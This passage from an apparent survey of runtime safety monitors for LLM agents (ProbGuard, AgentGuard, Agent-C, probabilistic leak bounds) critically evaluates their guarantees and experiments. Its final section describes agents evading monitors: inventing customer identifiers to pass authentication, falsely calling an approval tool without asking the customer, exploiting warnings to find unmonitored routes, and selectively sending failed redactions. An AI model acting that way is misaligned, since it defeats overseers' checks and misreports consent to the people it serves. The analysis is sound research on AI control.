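If stopping is safe, such a chain would also give a bound for whole runs in stop mode. A run starts only if the initial estimate is at least θ, so the true satisfaction probability is at least θ − ε, and stopping later can only prevent violations. With θ = 0.9, the violation probability would be at most 0.2. But a robot that stops in the hallway while the stove is on will break the rule once ten minutes have passed, and neither mode has a fallback like the quadrotor's safety advisor to bring it back.

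The bound does not extend to reflect mode, because the chain models an agent that receives no warnings, and warnings are meant to change what the agent does.

The tested chains do not have this guarantee. It would require between 530 and about 100,000 runs for each household task, and Wang and colleagues used 30. Driving would need 185 to 1,016 runs even for a weaker version of the guarantee that treats unobserved transitions as impossible. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the shortfall and say they wanted to test whether the monitor is useful with a realistic amount of data. The figures in the tables are therefore observed rates. Most of the household percentages are consistent with 192 runs per setting. If that is the number, 2.60% means five unsafe runs, which would give an upper bound of about 5.4% on the violation probability if the runs were independent.

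### The choice of abstract states

Wang and colleagues note that their bound assumes the future depends only on the current abstract state, and that it doesn't cover errors from an inadequate abstraction. More runs would not correct those errors.

The stove example has this problem. Its three statements record whether ten minutes have passed but not how long the robot has been away, so being away for one minute and being away for nine are the same state. Suppose nine out of ten trips last two minutes and the tenth lasts more than ten. Once the robot has been away for three minutes, a violation is certain unless someone intervenes. Yet a chain based on the observed frequencies keeps the estimated risk of a violation at 10% throughout that trip, so a monitor with θ = 0.9 would never intervene. The countdown that Wang and colleagues use for traffic rules would solve this, but it adds states,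 so it requires more data.

Dhodapkar and Pishori tested the assumption that the next state depends only on the current one, using 357 runs in which Claude Sonnet performed 40 office and programming tasks. They sort situations into five risk levels, based on the most sensitive data the agent has accessed, the most powerful tool it has used and whether its actions can be undone. A statistical test rejected the assumption, and taking the last three states into account raised the accuracy of next-state predictions from 75.3% to 83.6%. They still kept the chain that uses only the current state, because adding the previous state did not improve the detection of violations.

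The monitor caught 94.7% of violations and raised false alarms in 11.8% of safe runs. An LLM that judged each step separately caught 52.6%, with false alarms in 38.2%. However, the type of task is enough to explain the monitor's result. All communication tasks and 80% of data-handling tasks ended in a violation, compared with 3% to 4% of technical tasks. A rule that flags every communication and data-handling task before the agent does anything would catch 180 of the 186 violations in the full data and wrongly flag 20 of the 171 safe runs. In a test set with the same proportions, the rule would catch 36 of 38 violations and wrongly flag 4 of 34 safe runs, which is exactly the monitor's score. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that tracking the agent's state detects violations better than knowing the type of task.

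The violation labels are also uncertain. They depend on which tools and files the agent used, so an email can count as a leak even if the agent had removed the sensitive data.

### When the prompt or the model changes

The shields in earlier sections model the environment, so their guarantees still hold when the controller changes. ProbGuard's chain models the agent and its environment together, so a new prompt, a new version of the LLM or a different mix of tasks can change any of its probabilities and make its estimates outdated. Wang and colleagues do not update the chain during operation and leave this to future work.

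*AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) proposes learning a Markov decision process (MDP) model of the agent while it works. The software records each tool call, updates the MDP and regularly passes it to a model checker, whose results can trigger an alert. Koohestani demonstrated this on RepairAgent, an LLM agent that fixes software bugs. Developers still have to define the states by hand, and he suggests automating this step.

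AgentGuard is a proof of concept with no measured violation rates. Its estimates come from observed frequencies, so they can be far off early in operation, and they have no confidence intervals. Koohestani uses Pmax to predict whether the agent will fix a bug, but Pmax assumes the agent makes the best possible choices. A prediction should use the agent's observed choices instead.

### Checking each call as the LLM writes it

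*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a system that enforces written rules about tool calls without modelling the agent. In one example, the agent may read an order only after it has successfully looked up the customer by email, and only if the shop's database shows that this customer owns the order.

When the LLM writes a call, Agent-C adds it to the record of earlier calls. It then uses a solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true, to check whether any continuation could still satisfy the rules. If none could, the call would complete a bad prefix, so Agent-C discards it. With an open-weight LLM, Agent-C can return to an earlier point in the text and generate a different call from there. Commercial providers do not give the access this requires, so Agent-C has to prompt their LLMs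 again.

Kamath and colleagues prove that every call Agent-C allows leaves the run compliant, whichever LLM generated it. For a rule such as "authenticate before reading", the guarantee needs no probability because every violation is itself a call that Agent-C can block, and a blocked call reads no data. A drone, by contrast, keeps moving when a safety layer rejects a command. Blocking calls can't enforce a rule that requires a later action, such as closing every opened file. Agent-C ends an unfinished run with an error status that the theorem for complete runs does not cover.

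The experiments used τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service with 115 retail and 50 airline tasks. Kamath and colleagues added 17 adversarial tasks in each area, in which the customer tries to get the agent to break the policy. They compared Agent-C with AgentSpec, which uses hand-written rules to block calls, and with DynaGuard, in which a second LLM judges each call against the policy. The table shows the retail results, where a task counts as completed only if the agent also followed the policy.

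| LLM | Safety layer | Runs within policy | Tasks completed | Harm in adversarial tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | None | 37.7% | 25.5% | 13.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% | 19.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | None | 93.0% | 76.5% | 29.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Agent-C | 100% | 80.5% | 0% |
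| GPT-5 | None | 91.9% | 71.0% | 3.9% |
| GPT-5 | Agent-C | 100% | 73.6% | 0% |

Agent-C's conformance was also 100% on the airline tasks and with two smaller Qwen models. Its gain in completed tasks was less consistent. On the airline tasks with Qwen3-32B, it completed 35.8%, compared with 38.7% for AgentSpec. It also took 44% longer per ordinary task than the same LLM without a safety layer, about 480 seconds compared with 333.

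### Conformance to rules and freedom from harm

The 0% harm in the table follows from the definition of harm. Kamath and colleagues count a run as harmful only if the agent broke the policy and completed the customer's forbidden goal, so a system with 100% conformance must score 0%. An independent measure of harm would have been more informative, though even finding no harm in all 17 tasks would only support an upper bound of about 16% on the probability of harm.

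An agent could follow their rules and still leak private data. The authentication rule requires the agent to find a customer record for the email address it was given. A stranger who knows Sofia Li's email address could therefore give it to the agent, pass the check and obtain the details of her orders.

In a second example, the shop's policy allows refunds to the original payment method or an existing gift card. Kamath and colleagues' formal version accepts any payment method whose identifier contains "gift_card", though they call it a faithful translation. It doesn't check that the card exists or belongs to the customer, so the protection depends on whether the refund tool does.

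A bound on harm would also require an argument that every harmful sequence breaks some rule. ProbGuard has the same limitation, because its estimates cover only the states that an expert has marked unsafe.

Writing the rules with LLMs takes less work but does not necessarily make them more accurate. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 translated the retail policy into Agent-C's language, and the rules gave the same conformance and task completion as the hand-written ones. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) are less optimistic about translation in general, citing a planning benchmark on which LLMs produced grammatically valid descriptions in 96.1% of cases, but only 24.8% to 34.2% had the intended meaning.

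### Uncertain facts within a run

Some rules depend on facts that the safety layer cannot establish with certainty, such as whether a file contains confidential data. In *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026) compute an upper bound on the probability that an agent's actions have broken such a rule.

In their example, file A is sensitive with probability 0.9 and file B with probability 0.2. The agent runs a redaction tool on A, which fails with probability 0.1, then merges the result with B and sends it to an outsider. The message leaks data if B is sensitive, or if A is sensitive and the redaction failed. If these three events were independent, the probability of a leak would be 0.09 + 0.2 − 0.018 = 0.272.

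But nobody knows whether they are independent. In the worst case, the tool fails only when A is sensitive and B is not. The probability of a leak is then 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. A monitor that blocks messages with a risk of 30% or more would block this one, whereas a monitor that assumed independence would let it through. The error from assuming independence can be much larger. If an agent runs the same redaction tool twice, the assumption lowers the calculated failure probability from 0.1 to 0.01, but a tool that missed a name once will probably miss it again.

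The time needed to compute the exact worst case grows exponentially with the number of facts. Solko-Breslin and colleagues therefore use an approximation that may overestimate the worst case but never underestimates it. As a result, the monitor may block some acceptable messages, but the bound remains valid if the input probabilities are correct. The method evaluates the actions taken so far and the proposed one, but unlike ProbGuard, it does not predict what the agent will do next.

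### How rare these guarantees are

Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing rules for LLM agents. Thirteen rely on temporal logic and one, ProbGuard, on probabilistic methods. The true number is somewhat higher, since a repeat of their search found eleven relevant works that the review missed, including AgentGuard. *SafetyDrift* is not among the 38 either, and the work by Solko-Breslin and colleagues appeared after the search ended.

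Even this longer list has few guarantees like those for drones and grid worlds. *SafetyDrift* and AgentGuard offer estimates without error bounds, and ProbGuard has a bound that its tested chains do not meet. Solko-Breslin and colleagues' method gives a proven upper limit only if the probabilities supplied for the individual facts are correct.

Dantas and colleagues also rate the evidence for the field's main claims on a scale borrowed from medicine. ProbGuard's early warnings and the 100% conformance of Agent-C and AgentSpec both get the lowest rating, meaning further studies would probably find substantially different figures. The rating seems right for the warnings, which come from seven driving scenarios. It is too harsh for Agent-C's conformance, which follows from a proof, but reasonable for the number of tasks its agents complete.

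### Agents that work around the monitor

Unlike a gust of wind, an LLM can respond to a safety layer by reading its error message and trying something else. Dantas and colleagues highlight *The Verifier Tax*, an experiment by Tanmay Sah and colleagues that tested two open-weight LLMs on τ-bench. The safety layer blocked up to 94% of the calls that broke the rules, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. Blocked agents often invented customer identifiers to get past authentication.

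Kamath and colleagues found no such collapse on the same benchmark. They used different LLMs, and Agent-C checks identifiers against the shop's database, so an invented one fails. It also gets the LLM to write a permitted call instead of only rejecting the forbidden one. But when an action requires the customer's approval, the setup relies on the agent to report that approval honestly, by calling a tool named "action_confirmed". An agent that had worked out that this call unlocks others could make it without asking the customer, and the run would still count as fully compliant.

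Dantas and colleagues suggest that probabilistic monitors avoid the problem because they warn a human instead of blocking the agent. But in ProbGuard's household tests, the warning went to the LLM itself, along with the state and the transition that had triggered it. An agent trying to finish its task could use this information to find a route that the abstract states do not capture, a possibility Wang and colleagues did not test.

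An agent that adapts to tool results can also invalidate the probabilities a monitor relies on. Suppose a hijacked agent redacts ten sensitive files, reads the results and sends only a file whose redaction failed. The redaction tool still fails 10% of the time, but every file the agent sends contains sensitive data. Solko-Breslin and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that attackers cannot influence tool failures. They argue that this assumption is reasonable if the tools process only trusted inputs or are robust to manipulation, but they leave testing it to others.
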